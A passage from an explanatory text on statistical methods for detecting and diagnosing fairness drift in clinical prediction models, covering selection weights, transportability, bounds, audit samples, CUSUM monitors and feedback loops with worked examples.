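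Weighting also reduced the information in the data to about 32% of what a representative sample of the same size would contain. UK Biobank is large enough to tolerate this loss, but a hospital with 60 cases in its smaller group is not. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (2023) weighted the same volunteers using a health survey instead of the census. Its weights ranged from 0.02 to 50.01, so some volunteers counted about 2,500 times as much as others.

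### Borrowing the chances from published figures

Many hospitals have no individual records of the people they did not see. In *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias*, Learoyd, Nicholas and colleagues (2024) instead used published tables to build weights for a study of patients admitted with COVID-19 to a group of hospitals in south London. In the first wave, after adjustment for age, illness and other factors, Black patients appeared to die at 0.63 times the rate of White patients. Studies of the general population, however, had found higher death rates among Black people.

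In national figures, the chance of being admitted to hospital with COVID-19 among adults who survived the period was 0.126% for White people and 0.238% for Black people. Each White survivor therefore got a weight of about 794 and each Black survivor about 420. The tables did not show how many of the people who died had been in hospital, so the researchers assumed 90% in every ethnic group, which gave each death a weight of 1.1. With these weights, the ratio of death rates rose from 0.63 to 1.06.

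Very large weights for survivors made the new estimate very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 2.00, which still includes the original 0.63. Learoyd and colleagues treat agreement with earlier studies as evidence that the correction worked, but this evidence is weak because an analyst who expects a certain answer may stop adjusting once they get it.

Their checks on the borrowed figures are more useful. The assumed 90% was too high, because only 72–82% of Londoners who died of COVID-19 died in hospital. Lowering it for everyone made almost no difference, but lowering it only for minority groups raised their estimated death rates considerably, and the researchers had only news reports to suggest how much lower it might be. An error shared by every group distorts a comparison far less than one that differs between groups, so an analyst should spend most effort on getting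 group-specific figures.

### Estimating performance where outcomes are missing

Sometimes one population has outcomes and the population of interest has none. A hospital may want to know how a model will perform on its own patients before anyone uses it there. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, set out when results from elsewhere can answer this. The analyst needs predictors and outcomes from a source population, and predictors alone from the target population. Two conditions must hold:

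- People with the same predictors have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations.
- Every kind of person in the target population can also occur in the source.

The model itself need not be a good one, because the aim is to measure its errors, whatever they are.

The weights differ slightly from the clinic's. There, the diagnosed cases were part of the target population, so each stood for itself and for similar missing cases. Here the two populations are separate, so each source patient stands only for similar people in the target. The weight is the odds of belonging to the target:

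weight = P(target | predictors) / P(source | predictors)

Suppose the source data contain 800 young and 200 old patients, and the model is wrong for 10% of the young (80 errors) and 30% of the old (60 errors), for an overall error rate of 14%. The target sample has 300 young and 700 old patients, so each young patient in the source data gets a weight of 300/800 = 0.375 and each old patient gets 700/200 = 3.5. The estimated number of errors in the target is 80 × 0.375 + 60 × 3.5 = 240 out of 1,000, or 24%.

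Steingrimsson and colleagues call a characteristic like age in this example a "prediction error modifier" because the model's errors vary with it. The analyst does not need to correct for a characteristic that differs between the populations but is unrelated to the errors. The method works for any measure that is an average over people. To estimate sensitivity, the analyst can estimate the share of people who are both sick and flagged, then divide it by the estimated share who are sick.

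Weights are not the only way to get from 14% to 24%. The analyst could model the error rate for each kind of patient and average its predictions over the target patients. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, combine the two:

1. Predict the error for every target patient and take the average.
2. In the source data, subtract the predicted errors from the actual ones.
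3. Weight these differences and add their total, divided by the number of target patients, to the average from step 1.

Suppose the error model predicts a 20% error rate for old patients when the true rate is 30%. Step 1 then gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17%. Among the 200 old patients in the source, the model made 20 more errors than predicted. With a weight of 3.5, these become 70 errors per 1,000, or 7 points, which brings the total back to 24%. If instead the error predictions are right and the weights are wrong, the differences between actual and predicted errors average out to zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because it needs only the weights or the error predictions to be right, though it can be wrong if both are wrong.

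Morrison and colleagues applied their method to a lung cancer model built with data from a screening trial. They took the target patients' characteristics from NHANES, the national examination survey, to estimate the model's performance among all Americans eligible for screening.

### Different patients and selective labels together

In practice, the source hospital will not have outcomes for all its own patients either. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) addresses the case where doctors at the source hospital test only some patients and the target hospital has no outcomes at all. It aims to estimate the model's average error at the target hospital before anyone there relies on the model.

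Write X for a patient's recorded characteristics, L for the model's error on that patient, and D = 1 if the source hospital recorded the outcome. Let p_T(X) and p_S(X) be how common patients with characteristics X are in the target and the source, and let π(X) be the chance that the source hospital records the outcome for such a patient. Then:

average error in the target = average over source patients of [p_T(X)/p_S(X)] × [D/π(X)] × L

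The first fraction corrects for the difference between the hospitals, and the second corrects for selective testing. If a kind of patient is twice as common at the target hospital as at the source hospital, and the source hospital tests a quarter of them, each tested patient of that kind gets a weight of 2 × 4 = 8. Patients without a recorded outcome have D = 0, so they get no weight.

The formula depends on four assumptions. Ulichney and Coston violated them one at a time in simulated data to see how their estimator would fail.

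| Assumption | Meaning | What happened when it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on observables | Among source patients with the same recorded characteristics, those with and without a recorded outcome have the same risk | Bias grew with the violation |
| Covariate shift | Patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk at both hospitals | Bias grew with the violation |
| Positivity | The source hospital tests some patients of every kind | Still unbiased |
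| Bounded likelihood ratio | No kind of patient is overwhelmingly more common at the target than at the source | The least biased of the methods compared |

Nobody can check the first two assumptions with the data the method uses, and violating them did the most harm. The positivity result is no reassurance about a group without outcomes, because the simulation removed outcomes only at one extreme of the source population, where the estimator could probably extrapolate from neighbouring patients.

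Their estimator has the same doubly robust form as Morrison and colleagues' estimator, with a weight that corrects for both problems. It fits the supporting models on one part of the data and applies them to another, so that reusing the same data does not mask overfitting by flexible machine-learning models. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the weights and the predicted losses, so it is much smaller than either error when both are small.

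Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained a model on hospital 208, whose patients are close to the database's average in age and ethnicity. The target hospitals were 443, which had younger patients and more African American patients; 199, which had more White patients; and 283, which had older patients and more patients whose ethnicity was unknown or "other".

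One experiment used real patients but simulated outcomes, so the researchers knew the true error. Older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to have their outcome recorded. The doubly robust estimator had the least bias at all three target hospitals. A method that corrected only for differences between the hospitals' patients overestimated the error, by more as testing became more selective. A method that corrected only for selective testing was about right when hospital 208 was also the target, but not elsewhere. Using the combined weights without predicted errors also gave biased results.

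The full correction's advantage was less clear in total error, which includes random variation as well as bias. At hospitals 443 and 199, one of the partial corrections did about as well as the full one, and at hospital 283 the results were too uncertain to rank the corrections. The experiment had only 20 simulated runs for each setting.

A second experiment used real laboratory results for heart strain (BNP), heart damage (troponin), muscle damage and low blood oxygen. The source hospital's unadjusted results gave much lower error estimates than the new estimator did for BNP at hospitals 443 and 199, and for low blood oxygen at hospital 199. At hospital 443, correcting only for differences in patients gave different results from the full method for muscle damage and low blood oxygen. In some other cases, such as troponin at hospital 199, the full method and both partial corrections roughly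 agreed. Nobody knows which estimates were right, because some patients were never tested.

The assumption about selection is also doubtful in this experiment. The recorded characteristics were demographics, details of admission and the type of intensive-care unit. Doctors order a troponin test when they suspect heart damage, so tested patients probably have more of it than untested patients with the same recorded characteristics. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that the assumption can fail when testing depends on unrecorded severity.

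They suggest applying the method to each subgroup to assess fairness, but their experiments do not include this. An analyst could also treat the reference period as the source and today's patients as the target, which would show how changes in the mix of patients have affected the fairness gap. This could not show whether the same kinds of patient now have different risks, because the covariate shift assumption is that those risks have not changed, so detecting such a change requires new outcome data.

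Another approach is to fill in missing outcomes with a second model's predictions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows how this affects a lender's comparison of the share of creditworthy applicants in two groups. Each group's estimated share is off by the fraction of its applicants the lender rejected times the second model's average error on them, and the measured gap is off by the difference between these two amounts. A model that is equally wrong about both groups can therefore still create a disparity if the lender rejects them at different rates. For example, if the model overestimates the creditworthiness of rejected applicants by 10 points in both groups, and the lender rejects 60% of one group and 20% of the other, the gap is off by 6 − 2 = 4 points.

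### The range that the data allow

When selection depends on something nobody recorded, an analyst can still work out which values are possible. Suppose outside data show that group B has 1,000 true cases each year. In year one the clinic diagnosed 600 of them, and the model had flagged 500 of those. The model may have flagged anywhere from none to all of the 400 undiagnosed cases.

| Group B | Cases missing | Lowest possible sensitivity | Highest possible sensitivity |
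|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 400 | 500/1,000 = 50% | 900/1,000 = 90% |
| Year two | 100 | 650/1,000 = 65% | 750/1,000 = 75% |

Sensitivity may have fallen by as much as 25 points, from 90% to 65%, or risen by as much as 25, from 50% to 75%. The clinic diagnosed every case in group A, whose sensitivity was 70% in both years, so fairness drift also lies between −25 and +25 points, and its direction cannot be determined from the data.

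The width of each range equals the share of missing cases, which is 40 points in year one and 10 in year two. A larger clinic with the same pattern of diagnosis would have the same ranges.

Further information can narrow these bounds. If the model scored everyone in group B, the clinic can count the people it flagged who never received a diagnosis. If there were 250 such people in year one, the model flagged at most 250 of the missing cases, so its sensitivity is at most 750/1,000, or 75%.

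A modest assumption can also help. If doctors tend to follow the model's flags, the model probably flags the missing mild cases no more often than the diagnosed ones, of which it flagged 50%. All severe cases have a diagnosis, so sensitivity would be between 50% and 70% in year one and between 65% and 70% in year two. The change could then be anything from a 5-point fall to a 20-point rise. The direction is still unknown, but this range rules out the 11-point fall that the monitor reported.

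### How strong the hidden selection would have to be

A sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to change the conclusion. (The name has nothing to do with a model's sensitivity.) Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, provide a formula for ratios between two groups. For each group, the analyst proposes two numbers:

- R is how many times more common the outcome is at the worst level of the hidden characteristic than at the best.
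- S is how many times more common some level of that characteristic is among selected people than among unselected people. For the group with the lower observed rate, the comparison runs the other way.

Selection can distort the ratio by at most the product, over the two groups, of:

R × S / (R + S − 1)

Their main example is a Brazilian study in which babies exposed to the Zika virus before birth had 73.1 times the odds of microcephaly, an abnormally small head. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. Suppose access to medical care could double the risk of microcephaly, so R = 2 in both groups, and that S is 1.7 for exposed pregnancies and 1.5 for the others. The largest possible distortion is then a factor of 1.51, which would reduce 73.1 to 48.4, so selection of that strength cannot explain the finding.

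The clinic's result is much more fragile. Among diagnosed cases in year one, the model missed 30% in group A and 16.7% in group B, a ratio of 1.8. The hidden characteristic is severity. The model misses 50% of mild cases and 10% of severe ones, so R is 5 in group B. All of B's undiagnosed cases are mild, compared with one sixth of its diagnosed cases, so S is 6. The distortion can be as large as 5 × 6/(5 + 6 − 1) = 3. Group A has no missing cases, so it adds no distortion. The true ratio could therefore be as low as 1.8/3 = 0.6, and selection could easily account for the whole difference.

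The bound of 0.6 is valid but loose, since the true ratio is 1. *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias* (Zetterstrom, Sjölander and Waernbaum, 2025) tightens such bounds by using the share of people selected. The clinic diagnosed 60% of group B's cases, and the distortion applies only to the other 40%. The model's true miss rate in B is therefore at most 16.7% × (0.6 + 0.4 × 3) = 30%, and the ratio is at least 30/30 = 1, which happens to equal the true ratio in this example.

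In practice, an analyst would not know that R is 5 and S is 6. Zetterstrom and colleagues suggest calculating both numbers for a recorded characteristic to get a plausible range. They warn that the method assumes the hidden characteristic explains all the remaining connection between selection and the outcome, which they consider a strong assumption in many real applications. *SelectionBias* (2023) describes software that calculates several such bounds.

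Smith and VanderWeele also offer a single summary value for readers who do not want to choose four separate values. If R and S are equal in both groups, the smallest value that could fully explain an observed ratio RR is √RR + √(RR − √RR). This is 16.6 for the Zika study, far larger than the effects epidemiologists usually see, and about 2 for the clinic's ratio of 1.8. Fairness gaps are often ratios of this modest size, so moderate selection can explain them.

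Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, estimate a model's performance in a target population while relaxing the assumption that similar people have the same risk there as in the source population. They multiply the odds of the outcome in the target population by e^η, where η = 0 means that the assumption holds. The analyst chooses a range of η using outside knowledge of how common the outcome is in the target population, then recalculates performance across that range.

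In an example using patients with heart disease, 18.6% of the source population had died within ten years. Allowing the target population's rate to be anywhere from half to double that gave η from −0.95 to 1.25, which multiplies the odds of death by between 0.39 and 3.5. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave everyone a 50% risk would score 0.25, so this model could be anywhere from fairly good to useless in the target population. Even a rough local mortality figure would narrow this range a great deal. In a fairness analysis, each group needs its own range of η, because the gap between two groups is most uncertain when their errors could go in opposite directions.

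### Collecting the missing outcomes

Collecting new outcomes can resolve the uncertainty that weights and bounds leave. The most direct method is to test a random sample of people whom doctors would not otherwise have tested. Because the clinic sets the chance of testing, it knows the weights exactly, and no hidden reason for selection can affect them.

Suppose group B has 10,000 members, of whom 9,400 had no diagnosis in year one, including the 400 missing cases. Testing 1,000 of the 9,400 at random would find about 43 cases. If the model had flagged about half of them, the estimate of B's sensitivity would be near 70%, with a margin of about 6 points either way. That is much narrower than a range of 50% to 90%, but about 957 of the 1,000 tests would find nothing. The clinic could find more cases by testing a larger share of people at high risk, as long as everyone still has some chance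 of being tested.

A blood test is cheap enough to give to patients at random, but random catheterisation would be hard to justify because it carries risks for the patient. A lender can do the equivalent by approving some applicants it would normally reject, and it loses money on the loans they do not repay. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* describes an algorithm that encourages this kind of exploration. In partly simulated tests, the algorithm did about as well on fairness as a system that could see every applicant's true outcome. The algorithm also pools data from all the lender's past rules, because an applicant whom the current rule rejects may resemble people whom an older rule accepted.

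An audit sample is a carefully drawn group of people whose outcomes staff follow up thoroughly. It can be small. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* (Chiolero, 2026) describes two American surveys of COVID-19 vaccination from early 2021. One collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users and overstated uptake by 17 percentage points. The other used a well-designed panel of about 1,000 people a week and came close to the official figure. The Facebook survey also tracked changes over time poorly, so an analyst cannot assume that its bias cancels out when measuring a trend.

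Most of the cost of an audit sample comes from reaching people. Van Alten and colleagues suggest telephoning instead of writing, paying participants, and focusing on the groups least likely to respond. Having experts review existing records is cheaper and can correct coding mistakes, but it will not find a disease that nobody tested for.

The third source is a survey that examines people whether or not they use the service, linked to the model's predictions for them. The survey may already exist, so the main difficulties are legal agreements, secure record matching and delay. A national survey may also include very few people from one hospital's smaller groups. Linking usually requires consent, which is another form of selection. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* (Chung and Lin, 2023) analysed a Taiwanese health survey of 15,247 adults, 87.74% of whom agreed to let researchers link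 their insurance records. If 12% of the true cases in such a survey refuse, the possible values of sensitivity still span 12 points, far fewer than 40.

All these methods can miss people who appear on no list, such as those without a fixed address, and the weights will not show it. If the list records only age and sex, the software gives every observed person an ordinary weight, and the weighted totals for age and sex come out right even though people with homes have been counted in place of people without them. The resulting estimate assumes that the model works equally well for both groups, which cannot be tested without some outcomes from the missing group. Outreach workers or shelters may be able to recruit a few dozen people, enough to show whether the assumption is badly wrong.

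New tests also cannot supply data missing from an old baseline. If the clinic began random testing in year two, it might establish that group B's sensitivity was 70% that year, but sensitivity in year one could still be anywhere between 50% and 90%, so the drift could be anywhere between −20 and +20 points. For some diseases, the clinic might be able to test stored blood samples from year one. Otherwise, it has to start collecting an audit sample when it first switches the model on.

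## Running the monitor and finding the cause of an alarm

Even a clinic that collects an audit sample from the first day has to decide what to compare each new result with and how large a change should raise an alarm. Few makers of medical AI seem to have settled this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release.

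### Fixed, rolling and reset reference periods

A fixed reference period stays the same while the monitor runs. A rolling one moves forward, so the monitor compares each quarter with the one before. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which looks for drift in online retail data, uses both and calls them fixed-reference and moving-reference monitoring. A reset reference stays fixed until some event, usually a model update, then starts again from the current value.

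Suppose a model's sensitivity at launch is three percentage points lower in group B than in group A, and this gap grows by one point a quarter. The monitor raises an alarm when the gap has grown by more than two points since the reference period. The developer updates the model every two quarters.

| Quarter | B's shortfall | Growth since launch (fixed) | Growth since last quarter (rolling) | Growth since last update (reset) |
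|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | | | |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2, then reset |
| 3 | 6 | 3, alarm | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 4, alarm | 1 | 2, then reset |
| 5 | 8 | 5, alarm | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 9 | 6, alarm | 1 | 2, then reset |

The fixed monitor raises an alarm in quarter 3. The other two never do, however long the trend continues.

A rolling monitor measures the gap's rate of change multiplied by the time between the two periods compared. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier would show a growth of 4 points and raise an alarm, and would also remove seasonal effects. But a shortfall growing by half a point a quarter would still not raise an alarm. After a sudden 5-point jump, a rolling monitor raises only one alarm, because the worse quarter then becomes the reference.

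Rolling comparisons are still good for catching sudden faults such as a broken data feed, since patients and medical practice rarely change much in three months. With a fixed reference, an imprecise starting value, such as the Veterans Affairs pneumonia gap between women and men, affects every later comparison. It makes sense to run both and to set a limit on the gap itself, because a monitor that measures only change won't detect unfairness that was present from the start.

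### When a reset is legitimate

A reset is reasonable when the old and new values no longer measure the same thing, for example after a change in diagnostic criteria or in who is eligible for the service. An update alone doesn't justify a reset, but a reset can also be reasonable for a replacement model if someone has measured the new model's starting gap and decided that it is acceptable.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, show how resets can let a model decay. Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the small losses that add up when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one. In one simulation, a manufacturer's updates alternated between lowering sensitivity and lowering specificity by 2.5 points, each time raising the other by 1.25, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25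 points. Under a policy that compared each update only with the last approved version and allowed losses of up to 5 points, the model ended up significantly worse on both measures than the original.

Comparing every update with the original model has a different flaw, which is that a model can lose all its later gains and still look acceptable. Because of this, the policy performed about as badly as approving everything in another simulation, where the proposed models improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Feng and colleagues controlled both problems by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that this guarantee assumes a constant population.

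The same reasoning applies to a fairness gap. If an update cuts B's shortfall from 10 points to 2, a monitor that uses the launch value and a two-point limit won't raise an alarm until the shortfall exceeds 12. Comparing with the smallest gap of any earlier version would protect the improvement.

An analyst can start a new reference period without losing the history by running the old and new versions on the same patients at each changeover:

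total drift = drift under each version + jump at each changeover

Suppose B's shortfall grows from 3 to 9 points under the old version. The new version has a shortfall of 7 points on the same patients, which later grows to 8. The total drift is 6 − 2 + 1 = 5 points, but a monitor reset at the update would show a drift of only 1. The calculation requires the same target population throughout.

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group convened by the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator. Its illustrative chart shows every intervention returning the magnitude of drift to zero. The return to zero is right if the intervention repaired the model, but a hospital could produce the same chart by changing only the reference.

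Updates can also affect groups differently without changing the usual measures. In the diabetes study by Bilionis and colleagues, predictions were unstable from one version to the next for 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. Such differences did not always show up in measures of overall performance, so a check at each update should also count how many predictions flipped in each group.

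### Cumulative sums and adaptive windows

A simple limit judges each quarter separately and misses a small change that persists. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds the small excesses together:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + (S_t − μ₀) − κ)

Here S_t is the size of the gap in period t, μ₀ is its average in the reference period, and κ is an allowance for noise. The monitor raises an alarm when C_t reaches a limit h. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a run of good quarters cannot build up a negative total that would hide later harm.

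Suppose B's shortfall rises from 3 points to 4.5 and stays there. The 1.5-point rise never exceeds the two-point limit, but with κ = 0.5 and h = 4, the sum grows by one each quarter and raises an alarm in the fourth. This version detects only a widening gap. To detect one that closes and reverses, the analyst needs to keep the gap's sign and run a second sum for changes in the opposite direction.

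Adaptive-window detectors such as ADWIN keep a window of recent results that grows while performance looks stable. The detector repeatedly splits this window into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. The analyst therefore doesn't have to choose a window length, which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) calls difficult because large windows may miss rapid changes and small ones may miss gradual changes. However, the detector resets its own reference when it drops the older results, so the analyst should store the launch values separately.

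Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that update an estimate of fairness and its margin of error after every decision. Some of the margins hold with a stated probability at any one moment, while other, wider ones hold with that probability at all moments together. Anyone who intends to act on the first bad result needs the wider kind. These monitors assume that the system itself does not change. If a gap jumps from 0 to 10 points halfway through the data, an average over the whole history will show only 5.

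### How many cases a monitor needs

Small groups limit every detector, because sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease. To compare two samples with n true cases each, a standard approximation is:

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the sensitivity and d is the change to detect. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a model with 70% sensitivity and a 5-point change:

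n = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 7.84 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,320 true cases

This is the number needed in each period to detect a change in one group's sensitivity. Detecting fairness drift takes about 2,600 true cases per group in each period, because the measure combines four estimates, one for each group in each period. Detecting a 10-point change takes a quarter as many.

Few services see that many cases in a smaller group. The Veterans Affairs surgical data contain about 14,400 operations on women a year. At the overall pneumonia rate, that would give about 330 cases. At 70% sensitivity, detecting a 5-point change for women would mean comparing two four-year periods. A hospital can use longer periods, pool data with other hospitals, or accept that it will find only large changes.

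The analyst should publish the smallest detectable change beside the result. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested a fairness audit on artificial patients with 16 diseases. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 true cases, so by their calculation the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. The lack of significance was therefore not evidence that the model treated age groups equally.

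Very small groups can also create large gaps. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) measured the largest difference in error rates between racial groups in data on reoffending. The test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model's gap was 100 points with every group included and 30 points without groups of fewer than 30 records.

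### How fairness monitors have performed in tests

Roy and colleagues used a CUSUM to track the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance. They ran it 48 times, three for each disease, with 1,200 patients in each time window. They took the reference values from eight windows. At window 20, they began lowering the model's scores for true cases in the disadvantaged group. They set the alarm limit at 4, 6 or 8 times the gap's standard deviation in the reference windows, with a fixed minimum.

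| Alarm limit | Shifts detected, out of 48 | Average delay | False alarms | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 windows |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 windows |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 windows |

A delay of 2.5 windows means the model scored about 3,000 more patients before the alarm. The averages also leave out the shifts the monitor never detected.

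The errors depended much more on the random draw of patients than on the disease. The researchers generated the data with three random seeds. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one seed and seven of the eight missed shifts from another, which had the noisiest reference data and therefore the highest alarm limit. A hospital therefore cannot safely copy an alarm limit that worked elsewhere, and a noisy baseline can make a monitor less sensitive as well as less precise.

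Narla used a CUSUM with a fixed limit on the gap instead of a reference period. The study covered 21 combinations of model and dataset, all after a correction intended to equalise the share of each group that got a positive prediction. The monitor added up any excess in the gap over 11 points. It flagged nine models almost immediately, because the correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points. It flagged another five after seven or eight steps of simulated deterioration, and never flagged the other seven. The gap in one of those seven rose from 1 point to about 13. A monitor that measured change from launch would have been more likely to catch that model, but would have treated the nine models' unfair starting gaps as normal.

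Monitoring only overall performance works poorly for small groups. If B makes up a tenth of patients and its accuracy falls by 10 points, overall accuracy falls by only one point. Giobergia and de Alfaro (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, changed the recorded outcomes of one subgroup at a time in census data on income. ADWIN, run on the whole population, missed 45% of these drifts on average. A method that checked each subgroup separately missed 15%, with false alarms in fewer than 2% of the runs without drift.

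That method monitored 192,099 overlapping subgroups, so an ordinary 5% significance test could have produced thousands of false alarms. It instead required a difference of about five standard errors. By the formula above, detecting a 5-point change then takes about 5,700 true cases rather than 1,320. A hospital that names a few groups in advance needs far fewer cases.

Dolin and colleagues propose testing first whether the data have changed, then whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, and then which subgroups are affected. This order saves effort because outcome labels are expensive. For fairness, however, the analyst should test each group without waiting for overall performance to fall.

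### When the model changes the outcomes

All these monitors compare predictions with outcomes, but acting on a useful model's predictions changes the outcomes. Suppose a readmission model flags 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B. Without extra help, each patient has a 40% chance of returning to hospital. A follow-up appointment halves that risk. Doctors arrange one for 90% of the flagged patients in A but only 30% of those in B.

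In group A, 220 flagged patients are readmitted, compared with 340 in group B. Measured positive predictive value is 22% in A and 34% in B, so the model appears to work better for the group that received less help. If B's patients later get as many appointments as A's, B's value drops by 12 points because better care has prevented 120 readmissions, but the monitor reports the drop as fairness drift.

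*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by defining performance separately for each treatment. Y(a) is what would happen to a patient under treatment a, and the monitor estimates how often Y(a) matches the model's prediction for that treatment. In the example, flagged patients in both groups would have the same readmission rates, 40% without a follow-up appointment and 20% with one.

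Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so the monitor must use patients who received treatment a and weight them by the inverse of their chance of receiving it, as with selection weights. The hospital knows these chances if it randomises the appointments, but has to estimate them if doctors choose. Feng and colleagues compare three things to monitor under each arrangement.

| What the monitor checks | Assumptions if the hospital randomises treatment | Assumptions if doctors choose |
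|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above set limits | Every kind of patient can receive either treatment | The same, and recorded information accounts for the doctors' choices |
| Predictive values in named groups stay above set limits | Every kind of patient can receive either treatment | The same, and recorded information accounts for the doctors' choices |
| Predicted risks are not overconfident for any kind of patient | Neither of these | Recorded information accounts for the doctors' choices |

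The checks on predictive values also require a preliminary study of how doctors choose treatments, unless the hospital randomises treatment. The first assumption becomes harder to satisfy as doctors place more trust in an accurate model, because hardly any flagged patients then go untreated. The check for overconfidence avoids this problem and needs no weights, because it compares each predicted risk with the outcome under the treatment the patient received.

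In simulations with a sudden shift in patients' risks, a monitor that ignored treatment was the fastest to raise an alarm when the shift affected everyone, partly because predictive value had already dropped when doctors began using the model. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the monitors that accounted for treatment, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the shift. Randomising helped only when the shift affected patients who received the treatment that doctors seldom chose.

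Feng and colleagues consider the overconfidence check, without randomisation, a reasonable choice for their readmission example. It is a good early warning of fairness drift, but it does not estimate the gap between groups, and it may raise an alarm because the model was never well calibrated for some small group. Comparing predictive values across named groups does estimate the gap, though the analyst must interpret it alongside prevalence. Averages over all patients cannot reveal fairness drift.

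Another option is a hold-out group, a random set of patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes this approach and notes that it can be hard to put into practice. These patients lose the benefit of the model's advice if it helps. A fairness comparison also needs enough held-out patients in each group being compared. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a test of whether predictions are changing outcomes, which a hospital could repeat from time to time.

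### The order of diagnosis

When an alarm sounds, the analyst should first check how many cases it is based on and whether chance could explain it. If patients may be in danger, the hospital should protect them without waiting to find the cause. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that a sudden, large drift in a diagnostic or triage system may justify temporarily suspending the system.

They also warn that different kinds of change can produce the same fall in performance, so the fall alone is not enough to identify the cause. The questions below are ordered so that each check can rely on the ones before it. For example, nobody can tell whether a disease has become more common until they know whether doctors have started testing more people for it.

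| Question | Check that separates it from the other causes | Response if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the served population change? | Compare everyone the model scored, including people with no recorded outcome. See whether the drift disappears when each group keeps its earlier mix of patients | Recalculate the reference values for the current mix, and check whether the newcomers get acceptable predictions |
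| Did testing or recording change? | Compare testing rates among similar patients in each group, and relabel a sample of old records under the current rules | Correct or reweight the outcomes in both periods before retraining |
| Did the outcome's frequency change? | See whether the scores of true cases, and of people without the condition, are distributed as before. Confirm the new frequency with an outside source | Recalibrate, and reconsider the threshold |
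| Did the predictors' meaning change? | Measure some patients in both the old and the new way, or compare sites that made the change with sites that did not | Repair or convert the input, then test again |
| Did the model get worse for the group? | Compare similar patients with verified outcomes and unchanged inputs. After an update, run the old version on the same patients | Reverse the update, or retrain with more data from the group |

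A change in population and a change in testing can both alter the mix of diagnosed cases. You can distinguish them using the list of people the model scored. The clinic's newly diagnosed patients in group B would appear on the year-one list if they had been attending all along without being tested, but not if they had been unable to get an appointment.

Relabelling old records shows whether the standard for a diagnosis has moved. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends a similar check for automated judges that grade medical AI: rescoring a fixed set of cases that clinicians have labelled. It adds that clinicians also need to review fresh cases, because fixed ones cannot show whether a judge is still reliable for current patients. Hospital coding likewise needs a review of recent records as well as old ones.

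A real change in frequency also needs investigating, because the model may have caused it. If readmissions have fallen mainly among flagged patients who received follow-up appointments, the model is probably working as intended. Recalibrating it to the lower rate would reduce those patients' predicted risks and could end the follow-up that was keeping them well.

A change in a predictor's meaning can often be traced to a specific date. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast-screening system whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment, although the AI model had not changed. If most of group B attended the hospital with the updated equipment, this fault would look like fairness drift. Recalibrating the decision threshold for that software version would be better than retraining the model on every hospital's images.

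An alarm can have more than one cause. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model that prompts early treatment, which may change patients' physiology, the tests doctors order, and how both relate to the diagnosis. The analyst should estimate how much of the drift each cause explains, using a decomposition where the data allow it, instead of stopping at the first explanation.

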